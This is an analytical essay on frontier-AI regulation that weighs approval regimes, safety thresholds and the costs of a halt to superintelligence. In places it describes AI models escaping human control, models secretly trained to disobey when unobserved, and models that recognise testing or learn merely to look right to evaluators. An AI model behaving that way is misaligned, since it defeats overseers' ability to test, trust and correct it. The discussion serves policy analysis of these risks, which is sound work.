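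Tegmark asked whether that meant after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." Ball also conceded that lawsuits don't deal well with extreme risks. If someone used a model to cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses. He proposed putting controls elsewhere, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could work well against biological weapons, but it does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control and can do harm without synthetic DNA.

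### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by refusing a good one. Suppose ten new medicines are waiting for approval. Nine of them would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Another year of testing would identify the bad one and prevent those 5,000 deaths, but 9,000 people whom the other nine medicines would have saved would die during that year.

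Only the 5,000 deaths caused by the medicine would have made the news, and the families would know which pill was responsible and which official approved it. If officials refused the medicine, the 9,000 would die of the diseases they already had, and few of their families would ever hear about it. Law & Liberty argues that this makes officials far too cautious, because people blame them for a bad approval and hardly ever for a refusal.

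Thalidomide shows how one country's refusal differs from a halt everywhere. The drug, taken for morning sickness, harmed roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Very few were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up its approval. Tegmark, who used the example differently in the debate, wrongly said that the drug caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. Americans could see that Kelsey was right only because other countries had approved the drug. A wrong refusal also becomes visible when people elsewhere are already using the product. If every country halted frontier AI together, people would have no other country to compare with and could not see whether the halt was a mistake.

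People also notice quickly when officials take away something they already have. Anthropic's customers knew at once when the company shut down Claude Fable. So the bias that Law & Liberty describes should be strongest for models that nobody outside the developer has used. Even for those models, the developer is a wealthy company that knows what it has lost and can lobby for approval.

### What delay cost in drug approval

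The best numbers on wrong refusals and slow approvals come from American medicine. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached the market in the United States and Britain over roughly the next decade. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag.

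In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law. He used sales and drug introductions from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, less than half of what he predicted. Patients wasted less money on drugs that didn't work, but Peltzman calculated that they lost more from good drugs that came late or never arrived. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

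His critics replied that new drug introductions were already falling before 1962, and that they fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas addressed this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, the stricter American law explains at most a further halving, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

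In 1992, Congress began letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, which made it possible to study the opposite case, faster approval. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years. The paper calculated the gain by converting the estimated economic value of earlier sales into years of life, not by counting surviving patients, so the result depends on the conversion rate used.

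This calculation might understate the harm from drugs approved close to a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data behind that finding.

Overall, the studies support the critics' claim that delay can lead to many deaths. They give less support to permissionless innovation, because the gain after 1992 came from hiring more reviewers, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The method is also hard to apply to AI. Researchers can use clinical trials to estimate how many people a delayed drug would have helped, but nobody has similar evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

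### What a halt to frontier AI would cost

If a halt covers only new frontier models, people can keep using the existing ones and forgo only the benefits that require more capable models. Most published figures instead measure how much people gain from models they already have.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour, and inexperienced agents gained the most. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI language model, so a halt in 2026 would not take away any of this gain.

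Gains on one task don't necessarily reach the wider economy. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data ended in 2024, when models were much weaker. Winter and Bullock report that by April 2026, engineers at some frontier laboratories said AI was writing a significant majority of the code for the next generation of models. But code is an input, and a company can produce far more of it without a matching increase in software that people want.

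Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary a lot. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American output by about 1% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that it would raise world output by 7% over a similar period. If the gain builds up evenly over ten years and a halt delays it by one year, output is slightly lower in each of those ten years, and the losses add up to 1% or 7% of a single year's output. For an American economy of about $30 trillion, each year of halt would cost between $300 billion and $2.1 trillion.

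These figures are probably too high for a halt that spares existing models. Acemoglu based his estimate on tasks that the models of the time could already do or help with, so most of the 1% gain he forecast would still occur. If half of the gain in each forecast depends on better models, the cost falls to between $150 billion and about $1 trillion per year of halt. One half is a guess, since nobody has measured the share.

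Neither forecast includes the possibility that optimists care about most, that much more capable AI would speed up science. In the debate, Ball imagined a system that fits a century of progress into a decade or less. About 10 million people a year die of cancer. If such a system led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. A halt might not delay the treatments, because clinical trials might be the real bottleneck or existing models might be good enough. But even if the chance of delay is only 10%, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths for each year of halt.

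Both percentages are invented, and changing them can easily make the estimated loss ten times larger or smaller. A serious case for a halt has to allow for the larger figure. Winter and Bullock add that capable AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a halt could increase some catastrophic risks while reducing others. They compare a halt to the overregulation of nuclear power, which they think probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels.

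### Whether controllable tools would be enough

Tegmark replies that a halt to superintelligence would forgo very little, because controllable tools can deliver the benefits. His examples in the debate were AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believed could soon save over a million lives a year. He would rather use tools in the meantime and get superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three.

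AlphaFold is strong evidence for him. DeepMind has published predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins, and two of the scientists behind the system shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It does one job, and nobody worries that it will take over the world. His figure for cars is much too optimistic for the near future. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, so to reach it, self-driving cars would have to prevent more than four in five of those deaths, including in countries that have none of these cars. In any case, a halt to frontier models would do little to stop companies from improving self-driving cars.

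Other gains have come from general models, sometimes on problems that researchers had already tackled with a narrow tool. In 2022 DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a system built specifically to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. For four-by-four matrices, it beat a method from 1969 only in binary arithmetic. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Google's general-purpose Gemini models write and rewrite computer programs while an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers from 49 to 48. Google said that a program AlphaEvolve wrote to schedule work in its data centers recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

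AlphaEvolve and the customer-support assistant both relied on general-purpose language models, so they are counterexamples if Tegmark meant that narrow tools are enough. But his word was "controllable", and a general model can be controllable too. AlphaEvolve keeps only the programs that score well on a test written by people, and Gemini in 2025 was far from superintelligent. Both examples fit his proposal if regulators set the capability threshold high enough.

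The superhuman AI mathematician that Ball described is harder to classify, and many of the largest hoped-for benefits would come from something like it. Tegmark would let a company sell it after demonstrating that it is a controllable tool, which again raises the problem of whether developers can prove this. If they can do so for very capable general models, a halt to superintelligence would forgo only the benefits that no weaker system can provide. Otherwise, the rule would also block many of the tools that Tegmark is counting on.

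## The defenders' case that other dangerous industries already do this

Defenders of affirmative safety requirements reply that companies in other dangerous industries already supply this kind of proof. In the United States, a company must satisfy a federal agency before it sells a new medicine, puts a new type of airliner into service or starts building a nuclear reactor. Each year the FDA approves around 50 new drugs and American airlines operate over ten million flights, so hardly anyone calls drug approval or aircraft certification a ban.

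In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The year before, the S.E. Massengill Company had sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after its laboratory checked only the flavor, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed over 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for requiring regulatory approval of frontier models, compares the AI industry with the drug industry just before the poisonings, because AI developers also decided for themselves what to test.

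None of these regimes requires certainty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a company launch a rocket if falling debris, toxic gas and blast would cause, on average, no more than one casualty per 10,000 launches. Defenders say they want the same for AI. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark said a company would have to show that "the harms are small enough to be acceptable".

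But these industries don't all define "acceptable" the same way. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, so it may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects. The limit for rockets stays the same however useful the satellite is. Tegmark wants something like the drug rule, with independent experts deciding whether a model would do more good than harm. Wasil and colleagues propose fixed limits on risk. A model with a 1 in 50,000 chance of enabling a biological attack and a good chance of curing a major disease might pass Tegmark's test, but it would fail theirs.

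### Thresholds and evidence

Under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, regulators choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and the developer must show that it stays below all of them. They offer these thresholds only as illustrations:

| Threshold | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | AI systems escape human control; AI-enabled biological weapons; AI-enabled hacking that threatens national security; other major threats to national security |
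| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions; widespread increases in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unexpected economic shock from automation; an unprecedented concentration of power |

The thresholds don't specify a time period. If 1 in 100,000 applies to each model and companies release 100 models in a decade, the combined chance of losing control could reach about 1 in 1,000. If it applies to the whole industry each year, the chance over the decade is about 1 in 10,000. Neither version is especially strict by engineering standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electronic safety systems, calls a failure "incredible" only if its chance is below 1 in 10 million a year. Developers may still find it very hard to show that they meet a limit of 1 in 100,000.

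The economic threshold is harder to defend. Dean Ball predicted that voters and threatened industries would push regulators to add job losses to any list of harms, and this list already includes an economic shock. The shock counts only if society has not prepared adequately, which is mostly up to governments. A developer could therefore build a model that never disobeys anyone and still fail the requirement because Congress had done nothing about unemployment. No developer could meet that condition alone, so the objection that the requirement amounts to a ban is a serious one here.

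In the debate, Ball said he wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. But he feared that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a beneficial GPT-7 because it would displace workers. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government.

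Wasil and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that a developer could submit. One is behavioral evidence, which comes from a model's outputs, like Tern's 30,000 clean tasks. It is more convincing when the tests are numerous, varied and representative, but it can mislead if a model has learned to give answers that merely look right. To check for this, a novice could rate a model's answers during training, and an expert would then judge whether the model had learned the task or just how to please the novice.

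Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Testers might give a developer 100 models, some of them secretly trained to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching. All 100 would behave identically during a test, so the developer would have to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. Developmental evidence concerns how the company built the model, and at best includes a mathematical guarantee that the model will stay within certain limits. Operational evidence concerns whether the company can protect the model from theft and respond quickly in an emergency, and whether its staff take safety seriously.

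Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. The paper acknowledges that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that few formal guarantees existed for frontier systems. A company could supply evidence about its operations right away, but a company that operates carefully can still build a dangerous model.

The paper also asks developers to understand their systems, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen unexpected damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and Feynman warned that a problem nobody fully understands can cause a catastrophe even if it hasn't yet. This requirement is stricter than drug approval, since the FDA approves some medicines without anyone knowing exactly how they work. An AI regulator that required this much understanding would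 probably have to refuse every frontier model of 2024. If it accepted strong behavioral and operational evidence instead, some developers might get approval.

### How an approval process could run

The process in *Certified Safe* is based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. For most of these projects, a board of agency officials, inspectors and independent experts would make the decisions:

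1. **Before training**, the developer submits the model's design, a training schedule, forecasts of what the model will be able to do at various points, and plans for safety and security. The board authorizes training once it has verified the forecasts and the protections.
2. **During training**, the developer tests the unfinished model regularly. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it has to revise the forecasts and may have to strengthen security. In extreme cases the board can pause training. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on the requirements for release and on tests for each one.
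3. **Before release**, the developer runs those tests and argues that the results meet the requirements. Agency staff have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, ideally without revealing in advance which ones they will choose.
4. **After release**, the developer may offer the model only under the approved conditions and must report incidents. The agency inspects the company and can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

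This avoids the problem Tern's developer had when proof was due before training. The developer only has to show that the training run will be secure and that its forecasts are reasonable. It can do this with results from earlier models and with scaling laws, which are statistical rules for predicting a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. For an unusual design, the board may accept forecasts with wide margins of error.

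A refusal doesn't have to be final either. If the board can't confirm that a model meets a requirement, it may ask for more tests or a better argument. If it concludes that the model doesn't meet the requirement, developers can change the model or how they plan to deploy it. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so they may prefer to change the deployment. For example, Tern might fail as a public product but pass as a tool for the company's own engineers.

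On paper, then, this process is not a ban. It could become one in practice if the board kept asking for more evidence and never decided. A deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act would prevent that, provided officials couldn't keep resetting it.

The more serious difficulty is what to test. *Certified Safe* rates two problems as unsolved: writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable ways to show that a model meets them. Without reliable ways to demonstrate safety, it warns, certification "will lose its bite". So a supporter of approval regulation concedes much of the critics' second premise, at least for 2024. Officials who lack reliable methods might approve models on weak evidence, much like the loose enforcement that the LessWrong commenter described. Or they might approve nothing, which would be a de facto ban.

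### Thalidomide and the "FDA for AI"

Tegmark used thalidomide to explain why a law can name unacceptable harms without defining superintelligence. He said it would have been foolish to ban only medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. The FDA instead makes the company measure all the side effects and benefits, and leaves the decision to experts who have no money at stake. An AI regulator could likewise ask for evidence about broad outcomes, such as the overthrow of the government, and let the company work out how its model might cause them.

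Tegmark's figure of over 100,000 American victims was far too high, because the FDA kept the drug off the market at the time. *Certified Safe* puts the number at 17 births in the United States, where the manufacturer had given samples to doctors. Tegmark's version would have counted against him. American companies had needed to submit evidence of safety since 1938, so 100,000 victims would have meant that approval regulation had failed.

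The true story supports him much better. When Frances Kelsey began reviewing the drug in 1960, she didn't know that it caused birth defects. She thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, and she became more worried after reading a British report of nerve damage. The law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, but the 60 days restarted each time Kelsey declared the application incomplete. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors abroad had discovered the birth defects. Because the company had the burden of proof, Americans were largely spared a harm that officials had not foreseen or written a rule against.

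Critics could fairly point out that Kelsey turned a 60-day limit into a delay of well over a year, and that officials could create a de facto ban the same way. In this case the delay was clearly worth it. But refusing a drug protects the people who would have taken it. An American regulator who refused to approve an AI model might not be able to protect anyone if the model were released in another country and escaped human control.

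Tegmark also expects an approval requirement to make companies compete on safety. The first company to meet the standard could start selling before its rivals, so its managers would see safety researchers as helping the company win rather than slowing it down. In his example, a company has a promising antibiotic that contains lead. If its scientists can't show that the lead is safe, they will try making the drug without it, and the regulator doesn't have to tell them how. *Certified Safe* adds that AI developers would have a strong incentive to keep the regulator's trust because they would need new approvals so often.

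That incentive helps only if making a product safer is the easiest way to pass. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing concealed what it knew about the plane's unsafe systems, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies responded to the pressure to pass by deceiving regulators. An AI developer might find this even easier, since regulators understand AI models less well than cars or planes.

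### What survives of the comparison

Critics object that drugs and aircraft have bounded uses, while a frontier model can do almost anything. The difference is real, but drug uses are less bounded than this suggests. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never considered, and they often do. *Certified Safe* also partly makes up for the lack of a list of uses by basing its requirements on where the company will deploy the model, so a model for a few trusted employees faces different tests from one for the public. This doesn't help with a model that anyone can download and modify.

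The objection about known failure modes is stronger. The FAA can require airliners to have at least ten minutes of emergency lighting because engineers know a great deal about what happens in a crash. It can also handle some novelty. When Airbus built the A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world, the FAA added 32 special conditions to its normal rules. One covered the stairs between decks, but people already understood how falls on stairs happen. An AI regulator may not think of a new kind of harm at all, or may assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones. It could also check each danger separately and miss what happens when several occur together.

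Unlike a drug, an AI model might also learn to behave differently when it is being tested, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory, but only because engineers had programmed them to. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was already evidence that AI systems sometimes recognized they were being tested. Clean test results may therefore be weaker evidence about a model than a successful trial is about a drug.

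Ball also objected to the comparison because he thought the FDA had locked in an outdated view of disease, though he didn't want to abolish drug testing. FDA trials measure average results across large groups, he said, while many patients now need treatment tailored to their own illness. He expected rules for AI to lock in today's assumptions in the same way.

In 2024, no known model had reached the computing threshold in *Certified Safe*, and training one with the corresponding capabilities would have cost over $150 million. The plan cites a projection that this cost would fall to about $1 million by 2028. If the agency kept the threshold fixed, it would miss dangerous models that needed less computing power, and it would have to oversee many more companies as computing got cheaper. The plan would let the agency change the threshold, but lowering it would add even more companies to oversee,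 and raising it would miss more dangerous models.

Despite these objections, the comparison shows that lawmakers can put the burden of proof on companies without banning an industry, but not that AI developers could meet it. Drug approval is not a ban, because companies have tests that can satisfy the FDA. Nuclear power is a weaker example for defenders, since many critics say that regulators came close to banning it.

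Defenders can answer that the drug law came before most of those tests. In 1938 the modern randomized trial was about a decade away, so Congress required adequate tests by whatever methods were reasonably applicable. Companies could meet that standard with the science of the time, and the methods improved later. A similar rule for AI would not be a ban, because a developer could comply by running the best tests available. But if those tests can't detect the most serious dangers, the developer could comply and still release a catastrophically dangerous model.

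## Irreversible harm as a reason to demand strict proof

Some people agree with the critics that nobody can yet show that a very powerful AI system is safe, and conclude that nobody should build one until someone can. They hardly see it as an objection that the requirement amounts to a ban, because they want it to halt development of such systems.

Miotti (2025) takes this position in *Taking control*, which he first wrote with Akash Wasil in 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The paper sorts AI development into three tiers by the computing power used in training. In the lowest tier, developers carry on as before. In the middle tier, they may train a model only if they give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Above 10^24 operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time, only a single international laboratory may train models.

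Miotti suggests that developers of middle-tier models might have to show, for example, that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions, that it can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety" and that developers may have to invent new methods. So his proposal openly prohibits the top tier and, by his own account of the science, comes close to banning the middle tier in practice. The middle tier might be less strict than that, since developers of weak models can sometimes show that their models couldn't do serious harm.

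In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for a halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that theirs would mean forgoing useful AI and hurting industry, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The halt might end once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

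They would also forbid training that uses more than 10^24 operations. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took four to five times that many. The limit looked like the frontier in 2023, but it would now prohibit training models well behind the frontier.

### Why waiting can pay

The economic argument for waiting comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked in 1974 when a planner should develop wilderness that nobody can restore afterwards. Suppose a dam is worth $100 million. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $160 million if left wild, which averages $90 million. A planner who compares the averages would build the dam.

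Suppose a one-year study would reveal the valley's value, and waiting costs $5 million. If the valley is worth only $20 million, the planner builds the dam a year late and gets $95 million. If it is worth $160 million, the planner leaves it alone and keeps that value. The average of the two outcomes is $127.5 million, which is more than the planner would get by building at once. Economists call the value of what the planner learns by waiting "quasi-option value".

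This effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, according to the OECD. If the planner could remove the dam and restore the valley cheaply, there would be little reason to wait. If the study taught the planner nothing, waiting would waste $5 million. When all three conditions are present, the effect can be strong. *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) found that a planner should postpone mining even when its expected environmental cost is no higher than elsewhere, as long as the cost is uncertain and better information is coming.

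A superintelligence that nobody can switch off would be like the dam, because a government that waits can still allow it next year but can't reverse the decision once it has. But the third condition matters as much as the second. A halt that also stops the research needed to tell whether a system is safe removes most of the reason for waiting. Miotti's answer is the international laboratory, which would keep studying powerful systems while everyone else stopped. Such a laboratory would be close to the sanctioned monopoly that Dean Ball feared.

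The same reasoning applies to investors. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects Fisher's work with Arrow to research on when companies should commit money they can't get back. This would explain Law & Liberty's prediction that investors might hesitate to back a company that may never get its license. A requirement could therefore slow development a lot even if developers could meet it.

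### When nobody knows the odds

Cass Sunstein thinks that strong precaution forbids every option, but he defends narrower forms of it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he says that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He adds in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He notes that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at low odds, and that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future. Sometimes, he says, nobody can assign probabilities at all, unlike with ordinary risks, where the odds are known.

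The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked on that last case in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Anyone who applied maximin to everything would turn down excellent gambles because of remote dangers. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner defended it only under these conditions:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
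- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes they find unacceptable;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable, and the available estimates of its probability are poor. Many researchers consider it a realistic possibility. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

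The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy 30-year-old might be content with the medicine of 2026, but someone dying of cancer has much to gain from better AI. Maximin also favors a halt only if the halt's own worst case is better than extinction, and critics can imagine a halt that leads to a war or leaves people defenseless against a pandemic. Gardiner's argument is therefore good support for caution about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that people with little to lose should accept a halt.

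In the debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark said that people learned to live with fire and cars by making mistakes, and that fire engines and seatbelts came later. He thinks this worked well because the mistakes were small enough to survive. With hydrogen bombs, he said, "one mistake was one too many", so nobody is allowed to buy one and pay damages afterwards. He considers superintelligence even more dangerous, because a few million Americans might survive the worst nuclear war, whereas losing control of a superintelligence might kill everyone.

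Ball replied that people have always used technologies to improve those same technologies, such as iron to make better iron, without losing control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been in the loop, setting the pace. Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark said that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. His point is the stronger one, because a company's good sense protects people only from dangers the company notices. But he accepts learning from mistakes for ordinary AI tools, so his argument can't show that any particular model needs strict proof until someone decides for which models mistakes would not be survivable.

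### What a year of delay has to achieve

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI progress would prevent 10% of those deaths, so that halting it for a year would result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.1 billion people alive. The halt would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.1 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the halt would have to lower that chance by about 0.7 points.

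Counting lives gives the same weight to a death at 90 as to a death at 9. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes the average person has about 40 years left. The table uses that number, along with the assumption that each person saved by AI would live another 20 years.

| What counts | Cost of a year's halt | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
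|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AI would prevent 10% of deaths | 6 million lives | 8.1 billion lives | 0.07 points |
| Lives, if AI would prevent all deaths | 60 million lives | 8.1 billion lives | 0.7 points |
| 10% of deaths, plus 100 billion future people | 6 million lives | 108.1 billion lives | 0.006 points |
| 10% of deaths, in years of life | 120 million years | 324 billion years | 0.04 points |
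| The same, plus a 10% better life for everyone | 930 million years | 324 billion years | 0.3 points |

At today's birth rate, 100 billion people would be born in about 750 years. Counting them makes a halt much easier to justify, because extinction would prevent all those lives and a year's delay would not. But a halt is harder to justify if AI would also improve people's quality of life. If it would make everyone's life 10% better, a year without that improvement would be equivalent to losing 810 million years of life, nearly seven times the loss from the deaths.

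If the risk is about 0.01%, as Ball estimated, even a year's halt that removed it completely would save only 810,000 lives on average and lose 6 million. On his numbers, a halt would save more lives than it lost only if he also counted future people and the halt removed more than half the risk. In his closing recap, Shapira misstated Ball's figure as 0.1%. The difference matters because at 0.1%, a halt that removed three quarters of the risk would break even without counting future people.

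If the risk without regulation is over 90%, as Tegmark estimates, a halt would break even by removing less than a thousandth of that risk, or less than a hundredth if AI could prevent every death. His estimate deserves some suspicion, though. He based it partly on a study with three MIT students, which found that one popular approach to controlling a superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Someone might find a better approach, and losing control wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Ball offered no calculation, but said he had not seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen.

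For someone in between, who puts the risk at 10%, a year's halt breaks even when it reduces the risk to about 9.93%. That reduction is small, but the halt must make the system safer, not just postpone it. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone this year and the same chance next year, the halt loses 6 million lives and saves none, though everyone gets another year before facing the risk.

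The risk could grow during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years of such progress, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than half a percent of the original computing power, perhaps on unmonitored machines. They would therefore restrict algorithm research as well as training.

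### From the stakes to a standard of proof

The break-even figures also suggest how much proof a regulator should demand. Suppose a developer wants to release a superintelligence, and another year of work would remove all its danger. Based on the first row of the table, the regulator should refuse if the chance of extinction is above 0.07%. The developer would have to show with 99.93% confidence that the system won't kill everyone, which is well above the 99% that might represent "beyond a reasonable doubt".

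If another year would remove only a tenth of the danger, the limit rises to 0.7%, and 99.3% confidence is enough. A regulator should therefore demand less proof when waiting wouldn't help much. This complicates the argument that safety is so hard that we need a long halt, because the slower the progress on safety, the less each year of halt achieves.

Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of losing control, which is about 74 times stricter than 0.07%. The same reasoning would justify their limit only if a year's delay caused no more than 81,000 deaths, or if the regulator counted about 590 billion future people. Neither assumption is absurd, but people who want such a strict limit need to defend one of them or give another reason.

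### Bostrom's argument for a shorter wait

Bostrom spent much of his career warning about extinction, but his 2026 paper favors fairly short delays in launching superintelligence. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. In that case, launching it immediately rather than never would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years per person, the limit would fall to 33%.

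Besides launching now or never, Bostrom considers waiting and calculates the best delay. In his simplest model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of other causes. Launching is best once another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die while waiting. Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of about eight months.

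However, that result depends on a death rate that is much too high for a short delay. Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year, to match 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years. On his other assumptions, the right answer is somewhere between the two results, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

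Bostrom's more detailed models favor a pause after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety work to speed up then, because researchers can study the real system, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems. The best pause is often a few months or years. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous system. They argue that once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which takes far more intrusive measures than preventing its training. A rule that requires proof before release therefore fits Bostrom's timing but comes too late for Scher and colleagues, whose argument fits a rule that requires proof before training.

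One of Bostrom's models comes close to an affirmative safety requirement. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and keeps testing it as safety work proceeds. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test with 20% probability. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom says a law permitting release once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but it could be difficult to write sensible criteria precisely enough. His doubts about such a law are similar to the critics', though his model shows why a regulator would want evidence.

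Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today, and when he posted it online, he emphasized that it leaves out factors that matter for the best timing overall. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. But considering humanity as a whole doesn't always lead to such a strict limit on risk. Binder's 2021 post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, since waiting exposes it to other catastrophes.

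Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations and also thinks that Bostrom ignores what people want. He says hardly anyone would accept a large chance that everybody dies in return for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence. Bostrom's averages also don't show how many people die. Very few people would call a launch successful if it was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, but it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

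### What a halt could make permanent

Extinction isn't the only irreversible loss in these calculations, since the deaths of the 6 million people who die during a one-year halt can't be undone either. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Defenders of a halt therefore need to argue more specifically that survivors can end a mistaken halt, while nobody can correct an extinction.

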